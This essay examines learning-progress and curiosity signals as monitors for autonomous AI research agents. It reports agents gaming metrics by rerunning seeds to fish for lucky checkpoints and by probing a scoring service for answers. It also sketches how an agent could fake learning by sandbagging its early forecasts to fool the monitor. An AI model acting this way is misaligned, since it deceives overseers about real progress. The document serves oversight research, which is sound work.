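# Learning-progress signals as a tool for monitoring autonomous research agents

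## Background: research agents, curiosity and the noisy TV

A research agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that proposes, runs and interprets experiments over many steps without a person directing each one. Such an agent may work for days and then present a chart showing a steady rise in its best score. The rise may mean that the agent has learned something about its problem, but chance or a flaw in the scoring can produce the same chart. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent has learned anything therefore needs some measurement besides the score.

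Research on curiosity in artificial agents offers a measure that might help to expose false progress in a research run, though few people have tested it for that purpose. People who build agents that explore for themselves have known since the early 1990s that an agent seeking surprise tends to get stuck on noise. One remedy was to measure learning progress, the improvement of a learner's predictions over time, instead of surprise.

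### The research loop

At its simplest, a research agent repeats a short cycle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the version that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released as autoresearch. The agent edits a training script, runs an experiment for perhaps five minutes, and reads the validation metric, a score on data not used in training. It commits the change if the score improved; otherwise it rolls the change back and tries something else.

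In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) ran a slower and fuller version at University College Dublin. Their agent worked on the design of an image-recognition network for about ten weeks, using some 150 computing jobs. On each pass it read the log of everything it had tried, proposed a single change with a written reason, edited the code, noted the plan in the log and submitted one job. It then recorded the score with a short interpretation and compared it with that of the current best design, the "champion". If the new design scored better, it became the champion, and otherwise the code change was undone.

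Under this rule, a plot of the champion's score can rise or stay level but never fall, whatever the agent does or fails to understand. Safdar and Saadeldin observe that the rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing, in which every step must go up from the current position. Because the rule compares only scores, an experiment that reveals why a whole family of designs cannot work can teach the agent a lot without changing the champion, while a trivial tweak that scores slightly higher replaces the champion even if the agent learns almost nothing from it.

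The loop also has no natural end. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which used such a loop to develop interpretable prediction models, instructed its agent not to pause and ask whether to continue: "Run until manually stopped. Always keep going."

AI companies now use agents for research on a large scale, mostly for bounded tasks rather than whole projects like the Dublin one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. According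 to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, although the mix of tasks also changed over those months.

In reporting its own numbers, OpenAI cautions that the amount of code a team generates is easy to count but that its relationship to research progress is uncertain. Someone overseeing a single run faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

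### Five forms of spurious progress

Spurious progress is an apparent advance (a higher score, a new finding, a claim of success) with no matching gain in knowledge or in the result people wanted. It comes in at least five forms, which need different checks.

Lucky scores are the easiest to understand. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order in which it sees the data, so the same recipe yields a slightly different score each time, and the best score from many runs overstates how good the recipe is. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training technique. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance improve their scores. One of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model in training).

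Some correct findings add nothing because earlier findings already imply them. Suppose an agent has established that accuracy rises steadily as the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If it then reports as a discovery that 50,000 examples beat 20,000, it has added no knowledge. An agent can also rediscover what others already know. The Dublin agent independently arrived at several results that are well established in machine learning. Whether such results count as progress depends on whether the overseer cares about what is new to the run or what is new to the field.

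An agent can also stay busy without making progress. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a theoretical paper on agent design, gives the example of an agent that keeps retrieving and re-summarizing the same cluster of papers that cite one another. In experimental work, the agent usually tries a string of small variations instead. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) attributes this to the loop itself, which, without outside guidance, tends to settle into local refinements of the current best result because the metric doesn't show which direction deserves attention. However, a plateau on the chart is weak evidence of this. The Dublin run had one several dozen hypotheses long, and a failed hypothesis can still rule something out.

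An average can improve while an important part of it gets worse. For example, a model that reads medical scans might be tested on a set where 90% of the scans show common conditions and 10% show a rare and dangerous one. If accuracy rises from 82% to 86% on the common scans and drops from 62% to 56% on the rare ones, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, and a keep-or-revert loop commits the change. These numbers are invented, but single scores do hide such differences in practice. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 36 long research tasks. Two had nearly equal final scores, 0.663 and 0.652, but one was clearly better at producing working code and the other at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks.

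Reward hacking is satisfying a metric without achieving what people meant it to measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents with access to a scoring service worked out the correct answers by changing their answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the score went up.

These forms can overlap. Owen and Bye think the reruns in their test were probably reward hacking as well as luck, since the transcripts show that both models recognized the effect on their scores and went ahead. Distinguishing the forms is still useful because repeated runs will expose a lucky score, but only a breakdown by category will reveal a falling score on rare scans. To guard against reward hacking, the overseer needs a measurement of the result itself that doesn't rely on the agent's account and that the agent can't alter.

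A measure of learning seems best suited to detecting redundant findings and idle activity, since in both cases the agent's predictions should stop improving. Reward hacking is harder to detect this way. An agent that works out how to extract answers from a scoring service has learned something real, and its predictions of its own score may improve as a result, but it has learned about the evaluator (whatever judges the result) rather than the research problem.

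### Four signals from research on curiosity

The study of curiosity in machines belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Often the reward for the task is rare. An agent in a maze with a single reward at the exit gets no feedback at all until it stumbles on the exit. Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at time *t* as

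*r*ₜ = *r*ₜᵉ + *β* *r*ₜⁱ,

where *r*ₜᵉ comes from the task, *r*ₜⁱ is the intrinsic part, and *β* sets how much the intrinsic part counts.

Methods differ mainly in what they use as *r*ₜⁱ. The four candidates in the table can also be used outside reinforcement learning, so the examples concern a research agent that forecasts each experiment's accuracy before running it.

| Signal | What it measures | Example |
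|---|---|---|
| Novelty | How unlike earlier observations the present one is, often from a count of past visits | The agent has never tried this type of network before |
| Prediction error | The gap between forecast and observation | Forecast 71%, result 74%: an error of 3 points |
| Information gain | How far new data move the learner's probabilities over hypotheses | The agent gave even odds that larger batches help; after the run it gives 80% |
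| Learning progress | The improvement of predictions over time | The average error was 7 points over twenty forecasts and 4 over the next twenty: an improvement of 3 |

Information gain and learning progress measure change in the learner, which is closer to what an overseer wants to know than novelty or prediction error, which measure how new or unexpected a single observation is to the learner. They are also harder to measure. Information gain requires explicit probabilities over hypotheses, and learning progress requires a history of comparable predictions. If the second twenty experiments were easier to forecast than the first twenty, the error would shrink even if the learner had learned nothing. The formal definitions in the next section address part of this difficulty.

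### Noise that looks like something to learn

A large prediction error is a poor guide to learning because some of the error may be impossible to reduce. Someone new to a town, for example, doesn't know when the bus comes. After two weeks at the stop, they know that it comes at about ten past the hour, give or take three minutes because of traffic. Observation has removed most of their initial uncertainty, and researchers call that part reducible, or epistemic. The remaining three minutes are irreducible, or aleatoric, because even two years of observation wouldn't remove them.

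What counts as irreducible depends partly on the observer. The three minutes were irreducible for someone with only a watch, but an app that tracks the bus would shrink them to a few seconds. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that a perfectly regular world can likewise be unpredictable to an agent with a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of its surroundings. The agent then has the same trouble as it would with true randomness.

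The noisy TV is a thought experiment about that problem. An agent in a maze is rewarded only for surprise. New corridors are surprising, so the agent explores, but as its model of the maze improves, familiar corridors soon give almost no reward. The maze also contains a television, and the agent has a remote control that switches it to a random channel. If there are eight equally likely channels, the best possible forecast gives each a probability of 1/8. A common measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome, which here is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Each press of the button therefore gives a reward of 3 bits, however many times the agent has pressed it before. Once no corridor gives as much, an agent that maximizes its reward stays in front of the television.

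A better model does not help, because the model in the example is already perfect. Burda and colleagues point out that a perfect model's expected reward equals the entropy of the transition (its average surprise), so the agent seeks out the transitions with the highest entropy. The problem can also arise without a remote control. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on when the agent finds it from one that the agent's own action triggers. The second is more troubling for research agents, because they choose their own experiments.

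Rewarding novelty instead of surprise partly protects the agent, because eight channels soon stop being new. But some agents could keep watching forever if the screen showed an endless series of new images, a variant that *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) considers. If the signal is learning progress, the agent makes a little progress while it learns that there are eight equally likely channels. Its forecasts then stop improving, and the signal drops to about zero. Information gain fades in the same way, at least for a learner that handles its probabilities correctly.

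According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber used prediction error as a reward in 1991, ran into the problem with random environments, and that same year proposed rewarding reductions in error over time. Researchers have since put noisy TVs in simulated mazes to observe how agents respond. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) recounts the move from rewarding surprise to rewarding learning progress as part of its argument about how language-model agents should investigate.

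For a research agent, the random seed, which is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, acts like the TV's remote control. Each new seed gives the same recipe a score that the agent could not have predicted exactly, and after the first several scores the agent learns almost nothing from more of them. The comparison is imperfect, because the agent in the maze stays at the TV when it is rewarded for surprise itself, while the research agent repeats its runs because a keep-the-best rule turns random variation into a higher score. Still, both agents are rewarded for noise when they should be rewarded only for learning, and a record of how well each agent predicts its results would show that its predictions had stopped improving.

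### Reading the signal and rewarding it

One way to use such a signal in a research run is for an overseer to monitor it from outside and decide whether to step in. People already do this by eye. During the Dublin run, the researchers noticed a plateau and rewrote the agent's brief to favor structural changes over tuning settings. Part of this monitoring can be automated. Li and colleagues use fixed rules to compute measures of the research process from logs and test results, without a language model as judge, though these measures cover the handling of scores and code rather than learning.

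In the other, the agent consults the signal itself and changes direction or stops. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* outlines such a mechanism. An inner loop flags the agent's current action when it is too dissimilar to the original research question, and an outer loop then determines whether the evidence justified the change of question or the agent merely drifted. This is only a proposed design, and it measures similarity to a question rather than learning, but it suggests where a learning signal would fit.

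In both uses, the signal serves as a monitor, a process that watches a run and raises an alarm. Nearly all curiosity research instead uses the signal as a reward. This includes the method that Hou and colleagues call Learning Progress Monitoring, despite its name, because the quantity it computes goes into the reward formula above and shapes what the agent does next.

When a signal is used as a reward, training pushes the agent toward whatever raises it, so the agent can learn to exploit any error in the signal. *BAMDP Shaping* accordingly treats an agent that keeps watching the noisy TV as a case of reward hacking, in which the agent exploits its curiosity bonus. A signal used for monitoring faces less of this pressure, but somebody must decide how low it has to be, and for how long, to justify interrupting the agent. A threshold set too high will halt an agent that is patiently ruling things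 out, while one set too low will waste days of computing.

A signal can therefore be a bad reward and still be useful for monitoring. If prediction error stays high for forty experiments in a row, rewarding it keeps the agent watching the noisy TV. But an overseer can use the same persistent error as a warning that the agent is either studying noise or using a model too weak for its problem.

The distinction holds only as long as nobody optimizes against the monitor. If developers train agents on the runs that set off no alarm, the monitor becomes a reward. Something similar can happen within a single run if the agent knows that an alarm will end its work and also writes the forecasts that the monitor uses to measure progress. The agent could then start with deliberately poor forecasts and gradually improve them so that it appears to be learning.

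## What learning progress measures and what theory can promise

Researchers have defined learning progress in several ways, which differ mainly in the errors they compare. The choice matters for a monitor because a careless comparison can show progress when an agent has only moved on to easier work. Even with a good definition, the monitor has to estimate progress from noisy results, and a value of zero has more than one explanation.

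### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, set out to repair the earlier scheme of rewarding prediction error, which keeps an agent in the random parts of its environment. The remedy was a second module that learns how large the error of the agent's world model tends to be in each situation. After every observation the module updates its estimate, and the agent's reward is the old estimate minus the new one. If the module expected an error of 0.50 and now expects 0.47, the reward is 0.03. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum

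E[Δ₁ + *γ*Δ₂ + *γ*²Δ₃ + …],

where Δ₁ is the fall in expected error at the next step, Δ₂ the fall at the step after that, and *γ* a number below 1 that makes distant gains count for less. A rise in expected error counts as a negative reward, so on pure static the ups and downs roughly cancel. In a later summary, Schmidhuber (2010) describes this reward as proportional to the expected first derivative of prediction error, which is the slope of the error curve.

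Schmidhuber tested a curious agent in a simulated 100-state world that reacted to it partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The agent reduced its model's error on the rule-governed reactions up to ten times faster than an agent that explored at random. Random exploration is a weak baseline, though, and the comparison doesn't show how much better the new reward was than the old one.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restated the idea in terms of data compression. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can give short codes to the outcomes it considers likely. Let *C*(*p*, *h*) be the length in bits of a program *p* that reproduces the whole history *h* of the agent's observations. When learning replaces an old program with a new one, the reward is the number of bits saved:

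*r* = *C*(*p*_old, *h*) − *C*(*p*_new, *h*).

An agent that discovered Newton's law of gravity would get a large reward of this kind, because a short formula compresses the records of many falling objects. The agent would get no reward for watching a dark room or a screen of white noise, because it can compress its record of the dark room almost completely from the start and can never compress the noise.

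Schmidhuber insists that the old and new compressors be compared on the same data. This matters when a research agent's second twenty experiments are easier to forecast than its first twenty, because its errors could fall even if its forecasting hasn't improved. An overseer following this rule would have the agent's old and new forecasting methods predict the same batch. Memorizing noise also doesn't help a compressor, because whatever it memorizes adds to its length. Forecasting errors don't include that penalty, so an overseer who measures only errors should use experiments that neither version of the agent has learned from.

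The rule requires testing two compressors on the agent's entire history, which can take a long time, so the reward may arrive well after the actions that earned it. This delay is a serious problem for an agent that has to work out which actions earned the reward, but it should matter less to someone monitoring a run that lasts for weeks. Schmidhuber left open when one can measure progress accurately with little computation.

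### Comparing errors of the same kind

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) offers another way to avoid false comparisons, for robots that can't easily replay their whole past. A robot might practice gripping an object, which it predicts badly, and then switch to tracking a moving one, which it predicts well. If its mean error is 0.9 for gripping and 0.2 for tracking, a simple before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 0.7, though the robot has only changed activities. The rewards for such switches can exceed those for real improvement, and the robot then learns to keep switching.

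Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, measures progress separately for each kind of situation. At first, all the robot's experiences belong to one region. When a region holds more than a set number of examples, the program splits it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of squared errors. Learning progress in a region is

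*L*(*t*) = *ē*(*t* − *τ*) − *ē*(*t*),

where *ē*(*t*) is the average of the latest *θ* + 1 errors on that region's list and *τ* sets how far back the comparison goes. Typical values are *τ* = 15 and *θ* = 25. The index *t* counts only experiences in that region, so the robot can leave an activity and return much later without spoiling the comparison.

The averaging also answers an objection that Oudeyer and colleagues raise against the 1991 approach, which compares the error just before and just after a single experience. Random fluctuations can distort that comparison. It also fails for a learner that memorizes each example at once, because the learner's error on that example always drops to zero.

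For a research agent, the regions might be kinds of experiment, such as changes to the network's design, the training data or the learning rate. Someone would have to choose these categories carefully, because if they are too broad, a shift to easier experiments again looks like learning, and if they are too narrow, each contains too few results to measure progress.

### Information gain as a distance between beliefs

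Information gain concerns the learner's beliefs rather than its errors. The beliefs it holds before seeing some data are the prior, *p*(*θ*), and those afterward are the posterior, *p*(*θ* | *D*), where *θ* stands for a hypothesis or a setting of the model's parameters and *D* for the data. Hou and colleagues use the standard definition, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

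IG = Σ *p*(*θ* | *D*) log₂ [*p*(*θ* | *D*) / *p*(*θ*)].

If an agent gives even odds that larger batches help and moves to 80% after a run, its information gain is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. Schmidhuber recounts using this quantity as a curiosity reward in 1995, ten years before Baldi and Itti named it Bayesian surprise in work on human visual attention.

The formula measures how far beliefs moved, whether or not they moved toward the truth. If the next run sends the agent back to even odds, that adds another 0.32 bits, for a total gain of 0.60 bits, even though the agent believes exactly what it did at the start. If a learner updates its probabilities correctly, its total gain from any number of experiments, averaged over the results it expects to see, can't exceed its initial uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a question with even odds. This limit doesn't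 apply to an agent whose stated probabilities swing with every noisy result.

Hou and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, their version of learning progress is zero exactly when information gain is zero. The two measures should therefore agree on when learning has stopped, at least for an ideal learner with unlimited data.

### How the signals rank three sources

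Suppose a learner watches three sources over two periods of equal length. The first shows static, the second follows a pattern the learner can pick up, and the third is one the learner mastered long ago.

| Source | Mean error, first period | Mean error, second period | Learning progress | Bits saved per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
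| Mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the listed errors are mean squared errors and that individual errors are normally distributed. The learner then saves ½ log₂(1.0/0.6) bits per observation, or about 37 bits over 100 observations, minus any extra bits needed to describe its better model.

A learner that seeks prediction error cannot tell static from the learnable source in the first period and prefers static in the second. Learning progress is highest for the learnable source and zero for the other two. Information gain gives the same ranking if the learner updates correctly, but the errors alone are not enough to calculate its size. Novelty is equal for all three sources if the learner counts visits to each source, but highest for static if it counts individual pictures.

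Learning progress is zero for both static and a mastered source. This does no harm when learning progress serves as a reward, since the agent should leave both. But the difference matters to an overseer, because an agent on the mastered source has finished its work, while one on static is getting nowhere. The overseer can tell them apart by looking at the level of error as well as its change, since the error is 1.0 on static and 0.05 on the mastered source.

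### The cost of measuring a small gain

An overseer has to estimate the mean errors that the table treats as known. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the overseer averages *n* independent errors from each period. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(1/*n* + 1/*n*) = √(2/*n*), which is 0.2 when *n* = 50. A true gain of 0.1 is half the standard error, so it is effectively undetectable, and the measured change will have the wrong sign in about 31% of cases.

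For a gain *g* to equal two standard errors, each period needs 8/*g*² results. The gain of 0.4 in the table needs 50 per period, while a gain of 0.1 needs 800. Even with 800, the measured gain falls short of two standard errors half the time, because chance pushes it below the true value as often as above. For the measured gain to reach two standard errors four times out of five, each period needs about 1,600 results.

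Research runs rarely include so many forecasts. Even if the Dublin agent had forecast the result of each of its 150 or so jobs, the difference in average error between the first 75 and the last 75 would have had a standard error of 0.16 standard deviations, so only gains above about a third of a standard deviation would have stood out. If the jobs had been divided evenly among five kinds of experiment, a gain within one kind would have had to be nearly three quarters of a standard deviation to stand out. The robots had a similar problem. At the typical settings of Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the two averages of 26 errors have 11 errors in common, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.21 standard deviations.

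Testing the old and new predictors on the same data considerably reduces the number of results needed. Lucky and unlucky outcomes then affect both predictors' errors, so much of the noise cancels in the subtraction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls from √(2/*n*) to √(0.2/*n*), and 80 results give the same precision as 800 would with separate data. An overseer could apply this to a language-model agent by restoring its notes from an earlier date and asking it to forecast the same new experiments, once with the old notes and once with the current ones.

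Taking the absolute value of progress can make the noise worse, because random ups and downs no longer cancel. If true progress is zero and the standard error is *s*, the average absolute value is *s*√(2/π), which gives pure noise an average score of 0.16 at *n* = 50. A designer may take the absolute value so that worsening predictions also attract attention, since an agent that is forgetting a skill has reason to return to it. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) compare their method with baselines that include such a measure, the absolute change in a task's average loss adjusted for the number of samples.

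A source with a true gain of 0.1 would average about 0.18, barely more than static. A mastered source whose errors vary little would score close to zero. So an agent that maximized this signal would again prefer static to sources it had mastered, and might fail to distinguish static from a source it was slowly learning. Counting only positive changes halves the bias to 0.08.

Averaging before taking the absolute value avoids most of this problem. In a variant of the 1991 design, Schmidhuber trained a slow-learning network to predict the average change in the model's output and used the absolute value of that prediction as the reward. Over ten independent comparisons of pure noise at *n* = 50, the average of the absolute values is still 0.16, while the absolute value of the average is about 0.05.

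### Lucky draws and breakthroughs

Since averages need so many results, it is tempting to judge each result as it arrives. Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, studied a signal that does this. When a network learns by trial and error, working out how to adjust it after a result often costs much more computation than producing the result. Osband's method therefore scores each result first and learns only from the most promising. The score, which Osband calls delight, is

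*χ* = *U* × *ℓ*,

where *U* is the advantage, the reward minus what the agent expected, and *ℓ* is the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability with which the agent chose that action. A rare action that succeeds scores highest. In a test on handwritten digits, an agent that learned from only 3% of its results, chosen by delight, improved faster than a standard agent that learned from all of them.

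Delight fails in a situation that Osband calls the gambling pathology. One slot machine always pays $1. Another pays $50 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, an average of 50 cents a play. An agent that has learned to prefer the first machine still tries the second now and then, and eventually wins the $50. The reward is about $49 above expectation and the action was rare, so delight is very large. Learning from that result pushes the agent toward the worse machine.

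The problem arises when an inferior action's rewards vary widely compared with its disadvantage. In the example, the standard deviation is about $5 and the disadvantage is 50 cents, a ratio of 10. Osband analyzes the case in which the inferior action's rewards follow a bell curve. If the agent seldom takes that action, the action's reward exceeds expectations about once in 700 tries when the ratio is one third and 46% of the time when it is 10.

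As the agent improves, each false alarm gets larger. When the agent plays the bad machine once in 100 turns, the surprisal is 4.6 (in natural logarithms), and at once in 1,000 turns it is 6.9, so the same jackpot scores 50% higher. Osband reproduced the failure on the digits task by adding noise to the reward whenever the agent answered "0". The delight-based method did better than the standard one when the noise had a standard deviation below 1, but it collapsed at about 1, whereas the standard method declined gradually. When the noise affected every answer equally, the two methods declined together.

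No other formula based on the same information would help. Suppose there is a third machine that pays $50 every time, and the agent has rarely tried it either. The first play on it and a jackpot on the slot machine give the same reward from an action with the same probability. Any score computed from those two numbers must therefore be equal in both cases, although the first is a breakthrough and the second is a lucky draw. Osband concludes that telling them apart requires either statistics from several trials or a learned model of the rewards. A second play would usually be enough to distinguish them, since the third machine is certain to pay again and the slot machine has a 1% chance.

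A research agent that tries an odd design and gets a record score is in the same position. The score and the oddness of the attempt can't show whether the design is good or the random seed was lucky. Osband's argument doesn't apply to learning progress averaged over many trials, but that average needs the large numbers of results calculated above.

### Plateaus before sudden improvement

More data would not solve every problem. Blad and colleagues point out that a network's training can stall and then improve abruptly, and that its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) sometimes rises before the network performs better. A measure based on changes in loss is zero during the stall and negative during the rise, even if the network is changing in ways that will soon improve its performance.

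Suppose the errors in four successive periods are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2. Learning progress is then 0, 0 and 0.8. A monitor that halted the run after two periods without progress would stop it just before the improvement. At that point, the learner's errors look the same as those of a learner watching static, so even perfect measurement of the errors couldn't distinguish the two learners.

Blad and colleagues respond by looking for persistent change in the network's parameters instead of its loss, though they acknowledge that such change doesn't guarantee better performance either. An overseer usually can't do this with a research agent built on a finished language model, because the model's parameters stay fixed while the agent works. The agent keeps what it learns during the run in its notes, code and context, where an overseer might find signs of useful preparation that the forecasts don't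 yet reflect.

### Learnable for whom?

Zero progress can also reflect the learner's own limits. Ordinary mechanics determines the direction in which a robot bounces off a wall, but Oudeyer and colleagues note that predicting it would require perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. Schmidhuber uses the digits of π to show the limits of statistical learning. A very short program generates them all, but a simple statistical learner that looks at the last few digits guesses the next one no better than chance.

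Recent work tries to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can find. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs *P* that can predict the data *X* within a time limit, and choose the one that minimizes

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, the structure that the learner can extract, and the second is what remains random to the learner. Random bits have almost no epiplexity, because a trivial program predicts them as well as any other program can. A simple alternating pattern also has little, because a very short program captures it completely.

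A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small secret seed into a long string of bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is cryptographically secure, its output has, under this definition, almost maximal randomness and almost no structure for any learner limited to a feasible amount of computation. Yet anyone who holds the seed can predict every bit. An overseer who sees an agent's errors stay flat can therefore conclude only that this agent has found no structure in the source so far, not that the source is random.

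Finzi and colleagues found the same contrast among elementary cellular automata, which look much alike. Each is a row of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors. The researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps under different rules. With rule 15, the models' loss fell quickly and leveled off, as it does when a model soon masters a source. With rule 30, the loss didn't improve at all, although the rule is just as short and contains no randomness. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as training continued, and this rule had by far the most epiplexity.

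The simplest way to estimate epiplexity is to add up, over all of training, how far the loss at each step is above the final loss. If the loss stays at 3 bits for five steps, the total is 0. If it drops from 3 bits to 0 after one step, the total is 3, and if it goes 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, the total is 5. A stall that ends in a sudden drop (3, 3, 3, 3, 1) totals 8, so this measure fully counts learning that a period-by-period comparison would miss until the end. But it requires the final loss, which nobody knows until the run ends.

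Finzi and colleagues regard this estimate as crude, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Their more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives values several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order. They also stress that epiplexity doesn't depend on any particular task. A learner can extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the question it was meant to answer.

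Other researchers are building on the idea. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyzes Zhang and Levin's approximation of epiplexity, which developers can use directly as a training objective. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines "acquired epiplexity" as the number of new bits an agent learns about its environment in one episode, which is close to what an overseer of a research agent would want to know. However, the definition requires a variable, supplied by the benchmark, that identifies the agent's particular environment. Open research problems have no such variable, and in such cases the paper uses measures of compression instead.

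## Experiments in which curious agents are captured by noise

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress in 1991, but many later designers of curious agents did not use it. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) gave as their reason that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. They and others kept prediction error as the reward and tried to remove the noise from it. An overseer who wants to interpret a research agent's forecasting errors must also remove that noise, so it helps to know where these attempts failed.

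### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues first ran agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as their only reward. Many of the agents learned to play games well, and none were trapped by noise, so the researchers built an environment where noise could trap an agent. It was a maze of nine rooms, and the agent started in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an extra action that changed the channel at random.

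The experiment used two ways of turning images into something easier to predict. Random features come from an untrained neural network with random weights. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to keep information about what the agent controls. The television "drastically" slowed learning with both, but the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough. One plausible reason is that the goal carried its own reward, which could outweigh the television once the agent had stumbled on it. An agent rewarded only for curiosity would lack this incentive to leave the television.

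### What a prediction error is made of

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard formula from statistics to explain what a defence against noise has to do:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the spread of outcomes around their true average. If many copies of the forecaster were each trained on a different sample of experience, bias would be the gap between their average forecast and the true average, and variance would be how much their forecasts differed from one another.

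Suppose a network design has a true average accuracy of 74%, and individual results vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The forecasters predict 72% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected squared error is then 1 (noise) + 4 (squared bias) + 4 (variance) = 9, so a typical error is 3 points. More experience would shrink the variance, but removing the bias might take a better kind of forecaster, and nothing removes the noise. A curious agent should look for high variance, but it observes only the total error.

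The weak models that Burda and colleagues warned about add to the bias term. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm that could keep playing with a bunch of keys and ignore everything else, because its model is unlikely to predict where each key lands.

### Keeping only what the agent controls

Inverse-dynamics features are meant to remove the noise before the agent makes its prediction. In the 2017 design, one network turns each image into a list of features. A second network uses the features of two consecutive images to infer which action the agent took between them, and training on this task shapes the features. Leaves moving in the wind don't help identify the action, so this training doesn't push the features to record them. A third network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its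 squared error is the curiosity reward.

To test this, Pathak and colleagues started agents 270 steps from the goal in a maze from the game Doom and replaced 40% of every image with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features achieved a perfect score. A similar agent that predicted raw pixels had solved the maze without the noise, but performed badly when the noise was added.

The noise in that test did not depend on the agent's actions. With Burda and colleagues' television, however, the agent can change the channel, and the only effect of that action is a new picture. A network that has to infer when the agent took this action must therefore use the picture, which is probably why the features stopped filtering it out.

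Noise can also trap a curious agent in an ordinary game. In Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite, and the banks move to random places whenever the car moves from one maze to another. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker et al., 2022) describes an agent with inverse-dynamics features that explored at first, then drove in and out of the maze indefinitely, dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

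### Predicting a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) changed what the agent has to predict. A target network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers. The reward is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The same image always gives the same target, so the noise term is zero, and the designer can remove the bias by choosing a second network capable of matching the target network. The remaining error depends mainly on how many similar images the agent has already seen.

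In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, an agent with the random-network reward averaged 8,152 points, and an agent with no curiosity reward averaged 2,497. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image averaged 400. The game sometimes repeated an agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, a common way of adding randomness known as sticky actions. The prediction-error agent settled into moving back and forth between two rooms, because at the boundary a single repeated action determined which room it would see next.

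Random network distillation measures novelty and gives little indication of whether the agent understands what it sees. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations may have stayed rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

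The method also fails on a television that never shows the same picture twice. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested it in Minigrid, a simple world of rooms and doors, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. The agent explored well without this action and poorly with it. In principle, the agent could have learned to predict the target for each random picture perfectly, but there were always more pictures it hadn't seen.

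### Disagreement among several models

An obvious way to find high variance is to train several models and measure how much they differ. Pathak and colleagues trained five models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience, and used the variance of their predictions as the reward.

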